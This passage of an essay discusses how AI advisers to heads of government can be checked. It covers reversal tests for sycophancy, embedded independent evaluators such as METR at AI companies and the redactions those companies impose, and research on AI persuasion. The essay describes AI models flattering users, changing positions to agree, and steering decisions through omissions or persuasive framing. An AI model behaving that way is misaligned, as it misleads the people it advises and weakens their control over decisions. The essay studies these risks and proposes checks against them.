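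AI makers publish rules that forbid this. OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, tells models not to change their position just to agree with the user. It also says the facts in an answer should not depend on how someone phrases the question, which is almost exactly what the reversal test checks. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out even white lies and asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". It also says that Anthropic's interests should get no special weight in Claude's advice, except that Claude should weigh the harm its own conduct could do to the company.

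Such rules give the prime minister grounds for complaint if the model breaks them, but they are weak evidence of how the model behaves. Shapira and colleagues tested two Claude models, both released after Anthropic published its constitution, and one followed the user's suggestion far more often than the other.

Her office can run reversal tests itself, but it needs inspectors inside the company to learn how the company trains the model and what its own tests found. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto the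 six-member team's conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings.

This resembles the position of a Jesuit consultor, who lived under a rector but reported to Rome, except that a rector could not edit the consultor's letter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much editing can matter. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster.

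METR also had the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the missing evidence. It listed important evidence that it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what they are missing, whereas readers of the official critics in China often did not. They still have to trust METR's judgement on the central points, though a government could reduce that need by sending cleared officials to read the uncut version.

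OpenAI has a similar scheme. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups, including METR, and sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the groups' access appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised.

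METR's October assessment was about how far AI is speeding up AI research, so it is little evidence of whether Claude flatters prime ministers. Evaluators could test for that too. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, and a reversal test is easy for others to repeat. The evaluators should also be independent of the prime minister. Otherwise, a government that is a large customer, or that can threaten the company with regulation, might get both a flattering model and a favourable report on that model.

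### When the adviser steers its patron

All these safeguards strengthen the adviser against its patron, which can also be dangerous, as Machiavelli saw with very prudent ministers. If the prime minister can't silence an AI that knows far more than she does about the law, the ships and the insurance market, it could end up making the decision while she signs the papers, even though voters chose her and not the model or the company that trained it.

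Models can change people's minds. Chiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which an opinionated writing assistant influenced what people wrote and thought. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training and instructions made the models considerably more persuasive but also tended to make their claims less accurate. An adviser trained to win arguments against a prime minister might therefore be bolder than a flatterer but no more truthful.

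An AI adviser can also steer users without anyone intending it to persuade them. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot brought the views of people with opposite leanings closer together. This is welcome when the chatbot supplies facts they had overlooked. But if twenty heads of government consult the same model about their disputes, they may all make the same mistake.

An adviser can state an objection without trying to get its way. The model can tell the prime minister clearly that the escorts may start a war, show her its evidence and then help her carry out a lawful decision that it advised against. A flatterer also steers its patron, by making her surer of a plan she has not examined, but that does not make a strong-willed adviser safe. The Model Spec forbids a model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by leaving out relevant viewpoints. Anthropic's constitution likewise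 permits open disagreement but not manipulation.

Omissions are hard to see. If the model never mentions that the other country has backed down twice before, she can't object unless she already knows it. Her office could ask the model for the best case for and against the escorts, then have people on both sides list what it left out. Omissions that usually favour caution would suggest the model is steering her away from risk, and ones that usually favour her own opinion would suggest flattery. Officials who have studied the strait for years would be best at spotting what is missing, so she would be unwise to replace them with the model.

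A powerful user can also use an AI to improve a meeting without asking it what to do. Córdova and colleagues' AI facilitator helped groups by drawing out what their members already knew. A facilitator like this has fewer chances to steer the group toward a particular policy, although it still chooses whom to prompt and when to object.

The objection is most convincing against letting a model hold up a decision by itself. The promoter of the faith could be trusted with something close to that power because he was a known official whom the pope could question and overrule. For the escorts, the model should supply the objections, and a named minister, whom parliament can remove if he gets it wrong, should decide whether the answers are good enough for the ships to sail.
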